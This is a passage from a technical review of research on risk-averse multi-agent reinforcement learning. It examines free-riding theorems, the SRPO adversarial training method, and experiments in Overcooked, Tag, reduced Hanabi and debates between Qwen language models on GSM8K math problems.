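This threshold is 60% for a risk-neutral agent, 71% at τ = 1, 81% at τ = 2 and 96% at τ = 5. If p is the probability that the partner volunteers, the two players together earn 1.6 − 0.4p when the agent volunteers and 1.6p when it doesn't, so volunteering is better for the team up to p = 80%. A risk-neutral agent stops volunteering at 60%, which is too early. At τ of about 1.9, the agent's choice is also the best one for the team. A more cautious agent volunteers even when its partner would almost certainly have volunteered.

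*Playing it Safe* (2023) gives the general rule for games of this kind, which include voting and whistleblowing. If contributing is the safer action (in the Stag Hunt it is the riskier one), a more risk-averse player contributes under a wider set of beliefs about what the others will do.

### How the free-riding equilibria disappear

Qu and colleagues define the *degree of free-riding* in an equilibrium as the difference between the two players' expected private costs:

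d = | E[c(a₁)] − E[c(a₂)] |.

(The paper writes δ for d, but in this report δ is the deviation rate.) In the volunteer game, d is 0.4 if one player always volunteers and the other never does, and 0 if both volunteer equally often.

Without caution or randomness, the game has two equilibria in which one player volunteers and the other free-rides, and a symmetric one in which each player volunteers 60% of the time. A pair with one volunteer and one free-rider earns 0.8 per player on average, the best possible result. But if chance decides which agent in each training run becomes the volunteer, and agents from different runs are then paired at random, a quarter of the new pairs have two free-riders, who earn nothing. Another quarter have two volunteers, who earn 0.6 each. The average over all pairs falls to 0.55 per player, less than the 0.6 that agents would earn if they all always volunteered.

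To study the effect of caution, Qu and colleagues set the entropy weight ε to 0.2 and increase τ. At some threshold the free-riding equilibria merge with the symmetric one, which mathematicians call a *pitchfork bifurcation*. A numerical solution, with risk aversion applied after averaging over the agent's own choices, puts the threshold at about τ = 0.83:

| τ | Volunteering rates in a free-riding equilibrium | Degree of free-riding | Rate in the symmetric equilibrium | Symmetric payoff per player |
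|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% and 20% | 0.28 | 56% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 84% and 28% | 0.22 | 58% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 71% and 48% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 2 | none | – | 65% | 0.62 |
| 10 | none | – | 79% | 0.64 |

The merger depends on how strongly each agent reacts to the other. If one agent in the symmetric equilibrium starts to volunteer slightly more often, the other volunteers less. If this reaction is larger than the first agent's change, the gap between them widens with every round of adjustment until they reach a free-riding equilibrium. If it is smaller, the gap closes. At τ = 0, one extra percentage point of volunteering by one agent makes the other volunteer about 1.2 points less. Caution weakens this reaction, because an agent that volunteers less is more exposed to its partner, and its imagined adversary then makes the partner even less reliable. At τ = 0.83, each extra point makes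 the other agent volunteer exactly one point less, and above that value there is no free-riding equilibrium.

Ending free-riding can lower a pair's average payoff. In the free-riding equilibrium at τ = 0, the busier agent earns 0.55 and the other 0.83, an average of 0.69. Just above the threshold, both earn 0.60. The task needs only one volunteer, so a fixed division of labour is efficient as long as the partners stay together. If agents from different runs are paired at random, the risk-neutral ones average 0.57, while the cautious ones still average 0.60.

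### Why enough caution rules out free-riding

The theorem behind this example covers two-player games with a finite number of actions, a shared reward that stays the same when the players swap actions, and the same cost function for both players. For every such game and entropy weight, there is a constant C such that, if τ exceeds C/d², no risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) has a degree of free-riding above d. Halving the free-riding a designer will tolerate therefore quadruples the theorem's threshold for τ.

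The proof compares each agent's risk-averse value with its payoff in the worst case. Because of the entropy term, every agent takes each of its n actions with a probability of at least

m = exp(−v/ε)/n,

where v is the range of possible payoffs. The imagined adversary can therefore replace the partner's policy with any other policy for a penalty of at most log(1/m)/τ. As τ grows this penalty shrinks to zero, and the agent ends up maximizing its worst-case payoff plus the entropy term. Only one policy, x*, maximizes this sum, and since the game is the same from both sides, it is the same policy for both players. Each player's policy must lie close to x*, so the two policies lie close to each other and have similar costs.

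The printed proof loses a factor of 1/ε near the end. With the factor restored, the constant is

C = 2(ε log n + v)(c_max − c_min)² / ε²,

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest private costs. The form C/d² is unaffected. In the volunteer game at ε = 0.2, C is about 12.3 instead of the 2.5 that the printed formula gives. To exclude free-riding above 0.2, the theorem then needs τ to exceed about 308, although free-riding has disappeared completely at 0.83. The theorem gives the right direction, but it is useless for choosing τ.

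### Two robots and one load

Volunteering is all or nothing, while most effort comes in degrees. For effort of this kind, Qu and colleagues use the example of two robots that push an object towards a target. With the target at 1, robot i exerts a force aᵢ and receives

−½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² − ½aᵢ².

The first term is the shared reward, and the second is each robot's private penalty for effort. Two risk-neutral robots each exert a third of the effort needed to reach the target, so the object falls short by the remaining third. Neither robot does more because its own reward includes the full penalty for its effort but only half of the benefit.

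Now let the partner's effort be normally distributed with mean m and variance σ². For a robot with average effort a, the entropic valuation works out to

V = −(1 − a − m)² / (2(1 − κ)) − a²/2 + constant, with κ = τσ².

Caution gives more weight to the expected shortfall, 1 − a − m, and leaves the weight of the robot's own effort unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (1 − a − m)/(1 − κ) = a. If both robots are equally cautious, then m = a and each exerts

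a = 1/(3 − κ).

The entropy term gives each robot's effort a variance of ε/2, so κ is τε/2. The paper's main text uses τε instead, but its appendix uses τε/2, which matches this derivation.

At κ = 0.5 the shortfall counts double. A robot that treated its partner's benefit as its own would also count it double, and 0.4 each is the best equal effort for the pair. The imagined adversary gives the same result. It lowers the partner's effort from the real 0.4 to 0.2, and the robot's best reply to 0.2 is 0.4. As κ approaches 1, the imagined partner's effort falls to zero and the robot's rises to one half. Beyond κ = 1 the valuation is minus infinity and cannot be used to rank the robot's options.

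Expected utility first rises and then falls as the robots become more cautious. Excluding a constant loss from the robots' randomness, it is −0.111 at κ = 0, −0.100 at κ = 0.5 and −0.107 at κ = 0.8. Cautious robots do better than risk-neutral ones up to κ = 0.86. Beyond that, the extra effort lowers utility by more than the smaller shortfall raises it.

The constant matters for Qu and colleagues' "free-lunch" theorem, so called because adding risk aversion need not reduce performance. The theorem compares cautious robots with risk-neutral ones that are just as random, but this form of caution has no effect without randomness. Randomness lowers each robot's performance by 0.75ε. That loss is 0.75 at ε = 1, the value in the paper's plot, whereas caution gains at most 0.011 with the target at 1. The cautious pair beats a non-random risk-neutral pair only if ε is below about 0.015, and τ then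 has to be at least about 67 to reach κ = 0.5.

### The theorem on total effort

The general theorem allows any number of players and efforts with several components, such as forces in different directions. The shared reward must be a quadratic function of the players' total effort with diminishing returns, and each player's private penalty for effort must grow with the square of that effort. Qu and colleagues consider equilibria in which all efforts are normally distributed. Expected shared reward then rises strictly with τ over the range where the valuation is finite.

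The reasoning is the same as for the robots. The amount of randomness in each player's effort doesn't depend on τ, so only the average efforts matter. Private costs keep total effort below the level that maximizes the shared reward. The partner's most harmful deviation is therefore to do even less, and when a player prepares for that, its extra effort makes up part of the actual shortfall. The theorem doesn't cover the players' utility, which also includes their costs.

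The published proof covers only two players and describes the extension to more as straightforward. Its formulas for larger teams omit the products of different partners' efforts, which appear when the total is squared. In the robot example, direct calculation shows that each of N robots exerts 1/(N + 1 − κ), where κ is now τ times the variance of the partners' total effort, or τ(N − 1)ε/2. Effort still rises with caution, but κ reaches its limit of 1 at a smaller τ in larger teams, so τ must stay below 2/ε for two robots and below 0.5/ε for five.

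### Which deviations the extra effort protects against

So far the robots' partners have behaved as they did in training. The next table, which again leaves out the constant, shows what happens when the partner stands idle or does the whole job alone.

| κ | Robot's effort | With the usual partner | With an idle partner | With a partner who does the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −0.111 | −0.278 | −0.111 |
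| 0.5 | 0.40 | −0.100 | −0.260 | −0.160 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.107 | −0.252 | −0.207 |

Caution helps when the partner is idle but hurts when the partner does everything. The best reply to an idle partner is an effort of 0.5, which earns −0.250. As κ rises to 0.8, the robot's effort moves closer to 0.5 and the best-response gap shrinks from 0.028 to 0.002. When the partner does everything, the best reply is to do nothing and earn 0. The gap then grows from 0.111 to 0.207, because the more cautious robot loses more reward, both for pushing the object past the target and for the effort it uses.

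If the partner stands idle in some rounds and behaves as usual in the others, the risk-averse robot (κ = 0.5) earns more than the risk-neutral one, however often the partner is idle. If the partner instead does the whole job in more than 19% of rounds, the risk-neutral robot earns more. Testing only with idle partners would therefore overstate the benefit of risk aversion.

The gain with the usual partner also requires both robots to be cautious. If a robot with κ = 0.5 learns alongside a risk-neutral one, the cautious robot learns to exert an effort of 0.50 and its partner 0.25. Total effort rises from 0.67 to 0.75, as the theorem predicts, but the cautious robot's utility falls from −0.111 to −0.156 while its partner's rises to −0.063. One robot's caution has created free-riding in a pair that used to share the work equally. The same happens in the volunteer game. At ε = 0.2, an extremely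 cautious agent volunteers 95% of the time, and a risk-neutral partner who adapts to it volunteers only 15% of the time. Their degree of free-riding is 0.32, compared with 0.28 between two risk-neutral agents.

### Work that needs both agents

In the robot and volunteer games, one agent's effort can replace the other's, so the more the partner does, the less an agent gains by doing more. Economists call such efforts *strategic substitutes*. Efforts are *strategic complements* when the partner's effort increases what an agent gains by doing more, as with two people carrying a table that neither could lift alone. Much of the economic work on this distinction concerns *ambiguity*, or uncertainty without known probabilities. Eichberger and Kelsey showed in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* (2002) that ambiguity about other people's behaviour may reduce free-riding and increase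 donations to a public good.

*Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity* (Le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) compares a best-shot game with a weakest-link game. In the best-shot game, both players benefit from the larger of their two efforts, as when a single knight frees a village from a dragon. In the weakest-link game, they benefit from the smaller one, as when islanders each build a section of a dyke. Each unit of effort costs the player c. A cautious player gives weight w to the worst thing the partner could do and weight 1 − w to what it expects the partner to do. This is equivalent to preparing for a partner who deviates to the most harmful action at rate w, even if the actual partner never takes that action.

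In the best-shot game, the worst partner makes the lowest possible effort, so each extra unit of the player's own effort yields a full unit of benefit with that partner. If w is greater than c, both players therefore choose the highest effort, and caution ends free-riding. In the weakest-link game, extra effort yields nothing with the worst partner and at most 1 − w on average. If c is greater than 1 − w, both players choose the lowest effort, and the same caution ends cooperation.

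An experiment with 181 students in India and England fits this pattern. They chose efforts between 100 and 150, and each unit of effort reduced their payoff by 0.5 points. The safe choice was 150 in the best-shot game, which guaranteed 75 points, and 100 in the weakest-link game, which guaranteed 50. Among the 60 students who played only with local partners, 47% chose 150 in the best-shot game, while 65% chose between 100 and 120 in the weakest-link game. Of the 241 pairs of decisions in the whole experiment, 84 combined low effort in the weakest-link game with high effort in the best-shot game, and 42 did the reverse.

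But the students may not have been cautious. Someone who simply expects their partner to free-ride should also choose 150 in the best-shot game. Le Roux and Kelsey did not measure the students' attitudes to risk, and everyone played the weakest-link game first. The students were also no more cautious with foreign partners, though the researchers had expected them to find those partners less predictable.

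The theorem on total effort excludes complements because it assumes that the shared reward has diminishing returns to the sum of the efforts. The theorem on free-riding allows complements, but its conclusion is then much less welcome. For example, the Stag Hunt satisfies its conditions. The game has the payoffs given earlier if the shared reward is 6 when both players hunt stag and 2 otherwise, and hunting stag subtracts 2 from a player's own payoff. When τ is large, both players mostly hunt hare, and their degree of free-riding is zero because neither contributes anything.

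### Larger teams

Qu and colleagues prove the free-riding theorem only for two players. The argument seems to extend to larger teams of identical agents if log(1/m) is multiplied by the number of partners, so the required τ grows with team size. Related work on ambiguity suggests that caution can be more valuable in larger groups. Koessler and Pahlke (2025), in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, study volunteer games in which players know only part of how the others behave and prepare for the worst case consistent with what they know.

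In one example, ten people benefit if at least one volunteer succeeds. Each volunteer fails half the time and gives up a third of what success is worth to one person. With full information, only one person volunteers in equilibrium, because a second would raise the chance of success only from one half to three quarters. The group would do best with four volunteers, since all ten benefit from each improvement. If people learn only whether there was at least one volunteer, four volunteers can be an equilibrium, because each of the four fears being the only one. The other six know that somebody volunteers, which is enough to keep them from joining.

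This is closer to a test of partner deviations than the two-player game is, because volunteers do fail and the extra ones serve as backups. If volunteers never fail, the extra ones add nothing. Koessler and Pahlke point out that everyone volunteering then gives the same average welfare as the symmetric Nash equilibrium, with less risk. They also find that when players choose how much to contribute, more ambiguity raises contributions if efforts are substitutes and lowers them if efforts are complements.

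Caution can also raise every agent's payoff in settings other than shared work. Lanzetti and colleagues call this "coordination via robustification" and observed it in traffic games and in competition between firms. A firm that guards against rivals flooding the market produces less, and when every firm does this, prices and profits rise at customers' expense.

### Conventions

Neither theorem helps agents agree on a convention. If two players receive 1 for choosing the same side of the road and nothing otherwise, and neither side costs more, the degree of free-riding is zero whatever they do. The proof of the free-riding theorem shows that all very cautious agents end up close to the single policy x*, even if they trained separately. In this game x* is a coin toss, so an extremely cautious agent earns 0.5 on average with any partner, including the one it trained with, while a pair with a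 shared convention earns 1.

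## Adversary-based training and its results with unseen partners

The theorems on shared work describe equilibria, but an agent in a large task has to learn by trial and error and may never reach one. Qu and colleagues therefore also developed a training method, *Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization* (SRPO), in which a second neural network acts as the imagined adversary and plays the partner's part during training. They tested the trained agents with new partners in a simplified Overcooked, a game of tag, a small version of Hanabi and a debate between language models.

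### From PPO to SRPO

SRPO builds on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. The agent plays some rounds, and a second network, the *critic*, predicts the return from each situation. The *advantage* A of an action is the amount by which its result beat the prediction. PPO then changes the policy to maximize

E[ min( rA, clip(r, 1 − h, 1 + h) A ) ] + ε × entropy,

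where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and clip replaces r with the nearest limit if it leaves the range from 1 − h to 1 + h. Suppose that an action had a probability of 0.5 and turned out better than predicted. With h at the common value of 0.2, the objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and then stays flat, so a single lucky round can't overturn the policy.

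*Independent PPO* (IPPO) is ordinary self-play in which each agent runs PPO separately and treats the others as part of the environment.

SRPO gives every agent its own adversary. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ the real partner's current policy and q the adversary's policy. If L(π, q) is the first term of the PPO objective when the adversary sits in the partner's seat, the two maximize

agent: L(π, q) + ε × entropy of π

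adversary: −L(π, q) − KL(q, π′)/τ.

With two agents, training repeats these steps:

1. Agent 1 plays a batch of rounds with its adversary.
2. The critic's predictions turn the rewards from these rounds into advantages.
3. Agent 1 takes several PPO steps to raise its return. Its adversary takes steps to lower that return, while the KL penalty pulls it towards the way agent 2 currently plays.
4. Agent 2 does the same with its own adversary, which the penalty pulls towards agent 1.

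The two real agents never play each other during training. They influence each other only through the penalties, whose targets change as the agents learn.

The penalty determines whether an idle agent can rely on its partner. Suppose the real partner stands still in 5% of its decisions, and fetching an onion takes ten decisions. An adversary that stands still for all ten has a divergence of log 20, or 3.0, at each decision and 30 in total. At τ = 1 its penalty is 30 points, more than the 11 points an idle agent loses when nobody brings the onion. At τ = 10 the penalty is 3 points, so the adversary does better by standing still, and the agent can earn the 11 points only by carrying the onion itself.

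Qu and colleagues argue that keeping the adversary close to the real partner also stabilizes training, because unconstrained adversaries tend to make learning unstable and policies overcautious.

SRPO simplifies the theory by leaving the adversary's future penalties out of its training objective, although the value functions in the paper's appendix include them. This makes no difference in a game with a single decision, because the agent's policy doesn't affect the penalty. In a longer task, the agent's actions influence which situations come up, and the penalty is larger in some situations than in others. Leaving out future penalties can therefore make an agent more cautious than it should be under the theory. For example, the stag hunter with the 90% reliable partner at τ = 1 had a risk-averse value of 2.15 for the hunt, made up of an average payoff of 0.57 with the imagined partner and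 a penalty of 1.58. If this hunter could first choose between joining the hunt and a sure payoff of 1, it should join according to the theory, but an SRPO agent would learn that joining earns 0.57 and take the sure payoff.

SRPO needs twice as many policies as there are agents, which becomes computationally demanding for larger teams. In four-player Hanabi, Qu and colleagues therefore trained only two policies, one shared by all players and one for an adversary that took a randomly chosen seat in each round. Each player trained with at most one adversary at a time.

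### Settings of the four experiments

| Task | Training runs per method | Steps of play in training | Entropy weight ε | Risk aversion τ | Product ετ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked gridworld | 30 | 2 million | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Tag | 30 | 30 million | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Hanabi | 10 | 30 million | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Debate | not given | not given | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The product ετ is easier to compare across tasks than τ, because rescaling the rewards changes τ and ε in opposite directions and leaves their product the same. In Tag, for example, Qu and colleagues divided the game's rewards by ten, so their τ of 10 corresponds to a τ of 1 in the original points. The degree of caution, measured by ετ, differs greatly across the four experiments, and Qu and colleagues don't explain how they chose it.

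IPPO and SRPO used the same number of steps and took about the same time to train. Each round of IPPO trains two agents, while each round of SRPO trains one agent and one adversary. If the totals in the table cover all rounds, each SRPO agent learned from half as many rounds as an IPPO agent, which would make SRPO's results more impressive.

For the first three tasks, the paper presents returns in charts without stating averages in the text. The number of test rounds per pairing also differs between the captions and the appendix, with 10 or 100 for Overcooked and 100 or 50 for Hanabi. The direction of the results is clear, but retention is hard to calculate from them.

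### The Overcooked gridworld

The kitchen is a five-by-five grid with two onion sources and a pot in the middle. An empty source refills with probability 0.2 at each step. Qu and colleagues arranged the results in a matrix with one row and one column for each of the 60 training runs. Each cell contains the average return of a cook from one run paired with a cook from another.

The IPPO part of the matrix looks like a checkerboard because pairings of two idle cooks fail and the others do well. The SRPO part has no such pattern. Both cooks work, and returns with unfamiliar partners are about as high as with the training partner. SRPO pairs also got higher returns than IPPO pairs in self-play, so robustness did not reduce self-play performance in this kitchen.

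With ε fixed at 0.1, the researchers then varied τ. At small values, the cooks still free-rode, as they did under IPPO. As τ rose, free-riding disappeared and separate training runs settled on similar policies. SRPO did better than IPPO over several orders of magnitude of τ. SRPO differs from IPPO in using a separate network for the partner and in making that network hostile. A separate network with little hostility didn't help, so the hostility probably caused the improvement.

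Qu and colleagues regard the disappearance of free-riding as support for their theorem on it, but the rewards suggest a different explanation. Each onion put in the pot gives each cook 11 points, enough to offset the penalties for 55 movements or five collisions, which is far more than any trip in such a small kitchen would involve. An idle cook would therefore have earned more by helping, unless its partner already collected nearly every onion. SRPO pairs earned more with two working cooks, so there were probably onions left to collect. If so, the idle IPPO cook wasn't in a Nash equilibrium and had simply failed to learn that working would increase its reward.

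This can easily happen early in training. A cook that moves at random is penalized for its movements and collisions but seldom delivers anything, so it may learn to stand still before it learns that delivering onions earns a reward. An adversary that stops delivering leaves more onions for the agent, which makes the agent more likely to learn this. If this explanation is right, training with a partner that stood still at random intervals might have the same effect without risk aversion. The paper doesn't include that comparison.

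### Tag

In Tag, two chasers try to catch a runner on a field with two obstacles, and both receive 1 point when either touches the runner. Qu and colleagues trained the runner and then kept its policy fixed, so the chasers' task was purely cooperative. They tested the chasers with teammates from other training runs, and then also with a runner the chasers had not trained against.

With the teammates and runner from training, IPPO chasers scored slightly higher than SRPO chasers. With new teammates or a new runner, the IPPO scores fell sharply and varied widely between pairings, while the SRPO scores hardly changed. The researchers attribute SRPO's slightly lower scores in training to the reward, which isn't the kind of function of total effort that their theorem requires.

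The paper also describes some of the IPPO chasers as free-riders, although its description of the task mentions no private cost of running. If there is none, the degree of free-riding is zero under the paper's definition, which compares players' private costs. A chaser can still become lazy, because it receives the same reward for a catch whether or not it took part. The theorem on free-riding does not cover such cases, so SRPO's success here is an empirical finding.

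Testing with a new runner exposes chasers to a change that SRPO's objective doesn't prepare them for, because its adversary changes only the teammate. Two active chasers may cope better with an unfamiliar runner than one chaser and a bystander would.

An agent may score well with new teammates because it can work with many kinds of partner, or because all training runs produced nearly the same policy, so that new partners behave much like familiar ones. Risk aversion can have the second effect, since very cautious agents in the theory all end up close to one policy. High scores between SRPO agents from different runs could therefore have either cause. Pairings with IPPO agents can distinguish the two, and in Tag the SRPO chasers did better with these partners too, including the lazy ones. This is the best evidence in the three games that SRPO agents can handle a partner who behaves differently.

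### Hanabi

Qu and colleagues used a reduced Hanabi with three colours and three ranks, so the maximum score is 9 instead of 25. In the four-player test, two players came from one training run and two from another. Every player therefore had one teammate who shared its conventions, which makes this a milder test than the one by Forkel and colleagues, in which all four players came from different runs.

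Both methods lost points with unfamiliar partners, but SRPO lost less than IPPO in both two-player and four-player games. Both used a low entropy weight of 0.001. Forkel and colleagues found that a higher weight closes most of the gap in full Hanabi, so the result doesn't show that SRPO beats a well-tuned baseline.

It is also doubtful that risk aversion caused the improvement. At τ = 0.01, the best adversary multiplies the partner's probability for each action by exp(−0.01u), where u is the agent's expected return after that action, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If each Hanabi point counts as 1 in training, the expected returns of two actions can differ by at most 9, so the adversary can shift the odds between them by at most a factor of exp(0.09), or about 1.09. The adversary would therefore act almost exactly like the real partner. For example, an action that the real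 partner takes 10% of the time would rise to 10.8% at most.

The guarantee for risk-averse policies doesn't explain the result either. It subtracts a term to account for an unseen partner's conventions. This term is already too large for the guarantee to be useful at τ = 1, and it is a hundred times larger at τ = 0.01.

Another possible cause is that the adversary's network has to imitate a policy that keeps changing as it learns. The imitation will lag and contain errors, and practice with a slightly inaccurate partner might make an agent less dependent on exact conventions. Training with an adversary that only imitates would test this. The Overcooked runs with small τ came close to such a test, but the paper reports no comparable series for Hanabi.

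### Debate between language models

The fourth task uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Two language models debate each problem in three rounds. In the first round, each writes a solution without seeing the other's. In the second and third, each sees both previous solutions and revises its answer. A model therefore has to accept correct solutions from its partner and reject incorrect ones.

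Qu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models, with about 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters. They set the entropy weight to zero, but language models choose their words partly at random, so the adversary still had rare mistakes to amplify. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and 1% of the partner's replies make the agent fail, then at τ = 10 the best adversary gives such replies 99.6% of the time.

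In the first test, models of different sizes trained with the same method debated each other. *Joint accuracy* is the share of problems for which both models gave the correct final answer.

| Models (billions of parameters) | SRPO | IPPO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.622 | 0.605 | 1.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.686 | 0.651 | 3.5 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.873 | 0.846 | 2.7 | 3.2% |
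| 0.6 and 3 | 0.616 | 0.573 | 4.3 | 7.5% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.848 | 0.711 | 13.7 | 19.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.732 | 0.709 | 2.3 | 3.2% |

SRPO did better in all six pairings, by 4.7 percentage points on average. Nearly half of the total improvement came from one pairing, in which the share of problems that at least one model got wrong fell from 28.9% to 15.2%. The average improvement in the other five was 2.9 points.

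In the second test, each model debated Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, another company's small model that had not been trained to debate. This table gives only the Qwen model's accuracy.

| Qwen model (billions of parameters) | SRPO | IPPO | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.378 | 2.7 | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.671 | 0.587 | 8.4 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.552 | 8.0 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.917 | 0.901 | 1.6 | 1.8% |

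This comparison is better controlled than the first test because both methods face the same partner. In the first test, SRPO models also had SRPO partners, so some of the gain may have come from having a better partner. The largest model already solved about 90% of the problems, so its relative gain in accuracy understates the improvement. Its error rate fell from 9.9% to 8.3%, a reduction of about 16%, close to the 18% reduction for the 3-billion-parameter model.

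The small gains may be due to chance. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems. If the researchers used all of them and the two methods' errors are independent, the difference between two accuracies near 0.6 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is more than the smallest gain in the first table. The gains of 8 points and more are too large to be explained by this sampling error, but they could still depend on the particular training runs. The paper reports neither the number of runs nor the spread between them for this task. The six pairings involve only four trained models per method, so one unlucky run would affect three of the pairings.

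Qu and colleagues used the training curves to check whether SRPO had simply made the models better at math. A model's first answer can't depend on its partner, so accuracy before the debate measures individual ability, while accuracy after it also reflects how the model deals with the partner's solutions. They report that SRPO changed only the accuracy after the debate, which during training was slightly lower than IPPO's, as one would expect with a partner that tries to mislead. The same breakdown for the Llama debates would have been more direct evidence, and it would also show whether the models did better than if they had ignored Llama and kept their first answers.

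The two tables together suggest that the smallest model still depended heavily on its partner. After SRPO training, it solved 40.5% of problems with Llama but at least 87.3% with the 4-billion model. The second figure is a lower bound because joint accuracy counts only the problems that both models get right. The smallest model could hardly have done so well without adopting the stronger model's answers. After IPPO training, the figures were 37.8% and at least 84.6%, so the difference was at least 46.8 points under either method. SRPO made the model more accurate with both partners without clearly making it less dependent on them. Adopting a much better partner's answer is sensible, and a robust debater would stop doing so only when the partner is weak.

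### Baselines and follow-up work

IPPO is the only other training method in these experiments. Qu and colleagues chose it because it scales well, and they argue that training with a population of partners is too expensive for language models. That reason doesn't apply to the small games. Population methods far outscored plain self-play in the football scenario of Wang and colleagues, so an improvement over self-play is weak evidence of how SRPO compares with the best methods for unseen partners. The experiments also include no human partners.

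All the tests replace the partner completely, so they don't measure how an SRPO agent's return changes when a familiar partner fails in 10% or 30% of its decisions, although the objective is designed for partners that stay close to the one from training. Gonzales and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the SRPO paper, did vary the deviation rate, but they used a different algorithm, so their results can't fill this gap.

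The closest follow-up, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2026), is by two of SRPO's developers. It proves that a two-player game has only one risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) if 16ε₁ε₂τ₁τ₂ exceeds 1. For identical players, this means ετ must exceed 1/4, whereas the earlier condition for easy computation required ετ to be at least 1. A single equilibrium would help with unseen partners because separately trained agents that reach it have the same policies. However, the proof covers the same two combinations of penalties as the earlier work, which do not include SRPO's combination of a KL penalty with entropy. Even if the proof covered that combination, only the Overcooked experiment would meet the condition.

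Zhang and Mazumdar also tested a new risk-averse algorithm in Tag, again with a fixed runner. Over five training runs, its average reward was 36.74 (standard deviation 2.65). MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees all agents' information, scored 35.50 (4.91), and MADDPG, an older method, scored 30.20 (9.53). The lead over MAPPO is half a standard error, so it isn't evidence that the new algorithm earns a higher reward. Its smaller spread suggests steadier training, though with five runs only the difference in spread from MADDPG is clearly larger than chance. The chasers always played with their training partners, so this experiment doesn't test how they perform with unseen ones.

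No independent replication of SRPO seems to have appeared since Qu and colleagues released the paper in February 2026. Other 2026 work on unseen partners mostly makes the training experience more varied instead. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block certain situations during training, which exposes an agent to many kinds of suboptimal partner. They report good results with both people and artificial partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines a varied population of partners with varied environments.

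## Other ways to get the same robustness

SRPO exposes an agent to partner behaviour that it would not meet in self-play. Other training methods do this without making the agent risk-averse. They make the partner more random, draw it from a varied population, or use an adversary that follows different rules from SRPO's. If these methods work equally well, the exposure may matter more than risk aversion.

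### More randomness

Forkel and colleagues started from IPPO, the baseline in the SRPO experiments, and raised the entropy weight ε. After training they *greedified* the policies, which means that each agent now always takes the action that was most probable under its trained policy. These are the average scores in full Hanabi:

| Players | Higher ε | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play at ε = 0.01 |
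|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 | 0.32 |

With two players, the higher weight lowered the self-play score by only 0.03 points. With five players, some of the gap remained, but a different network design raised cross-play to 23.59. The researchers also ran Off-Belief Learning, a method designed for play with strangers, which reached 24.30 with two players. Each of its training runs took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 hours for a high-entropy run.

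When this kind of training converges, an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/ε), where Q is the expected return after that action. This is the quantal response rule, so the trained agents approximate a quantal response equilibrium, the risk-neutral version of an RQE. At ε = 0.05, an action 0.05 points worse than the best one is still 37% as likely, but an action a full point worse practically never occurs. PPO programs usually rescale their estimates of Q, so the actual numbers differ. The partner therefore varies mainly in choices that hardly affect the return, such as which of two equivalent meanings it gives a hint early in training. Neither player can rely on a private code while the other keeps switching between the two meanings.

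Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative task of finite length has a threshold for ε above which training ends at the same policies from any starting point. These policies treat interchangeable options, such as the colours in Hanabi, alike. In their three-action game, two agents can match on action 1 or action 2 for 2 points or play action 3 for a safe 1. When the agents play actions 1 and 2 with probability p each, a slight preference for action 1 in one agent leads the other to favour it 4p/ε times as much. This preference dies out if ε exceeds 4p, which happens above a threshold of ε = 1.10. In the experiments the threshold lay between 1.0 and 1.2, and greedified agents above it always chose action 3.

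The proof assumes exact updates and a separate parameter for every situation, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim about noisy updates after finding a mistake. The result also depends on how the program rewards entropy. The usual PPO bonus counts only the entropy of the current decision. If the objective also includes future entropy, a higher entropy weight can strengthen a convention. Suppose a match on action 1 or 2 leads to an extra round with ten actions that all score nothing. That round adds only entropy, so agents that value future entropy have one more reason to settle on a match.

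### When randomness makes agents retreat

Entropy can also lead agents to choose a safe action, much as risk aversion does. In another of Forkel and colleagues' games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can send one of two signals, which have no fixed meaning, or show Bob the animal for a penalty of 3. Either player can also end the game for a score of 1. Signalling scores 10 if both players give the signals the same meanings and −10 if they give them opposite meanings, while showing the animal scores 7 with any competent partner.

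According to a calculation like the one for three actions, codes disappear above ε = 8.0, and in the experiments they disappeared between 7.9 and 8.1. At this threshold, Bob is so random before greedification that he guesses correctly only 71% of the time after seeing the animal. He averages 6.8 points, so Alice gets 3.8 by showing it and 1 by ending the game, and she learns to show it. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal to this Bob gives her −1.2, so she learns to end the game, even though showing it to a competent Bob would give her 2. With this penalty, showing the animal is better than ending the game only if ε is below about 4, where codes still persist, so no entropy weight produces the best policy for strangers.

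The same thing happened on a larger scale in Yōkai, a cooperative game with hidden cards. Self-play and cross-play scores matched only at entropy weights so high that the agents learned almost nothing. In Overcooked, by contrast, greedified cross-play scores in some kitchens kept improving as the entropy weight rose to 0.50, at least five times the weight used in earlier studies.

### Entropy as a control for risk aversion

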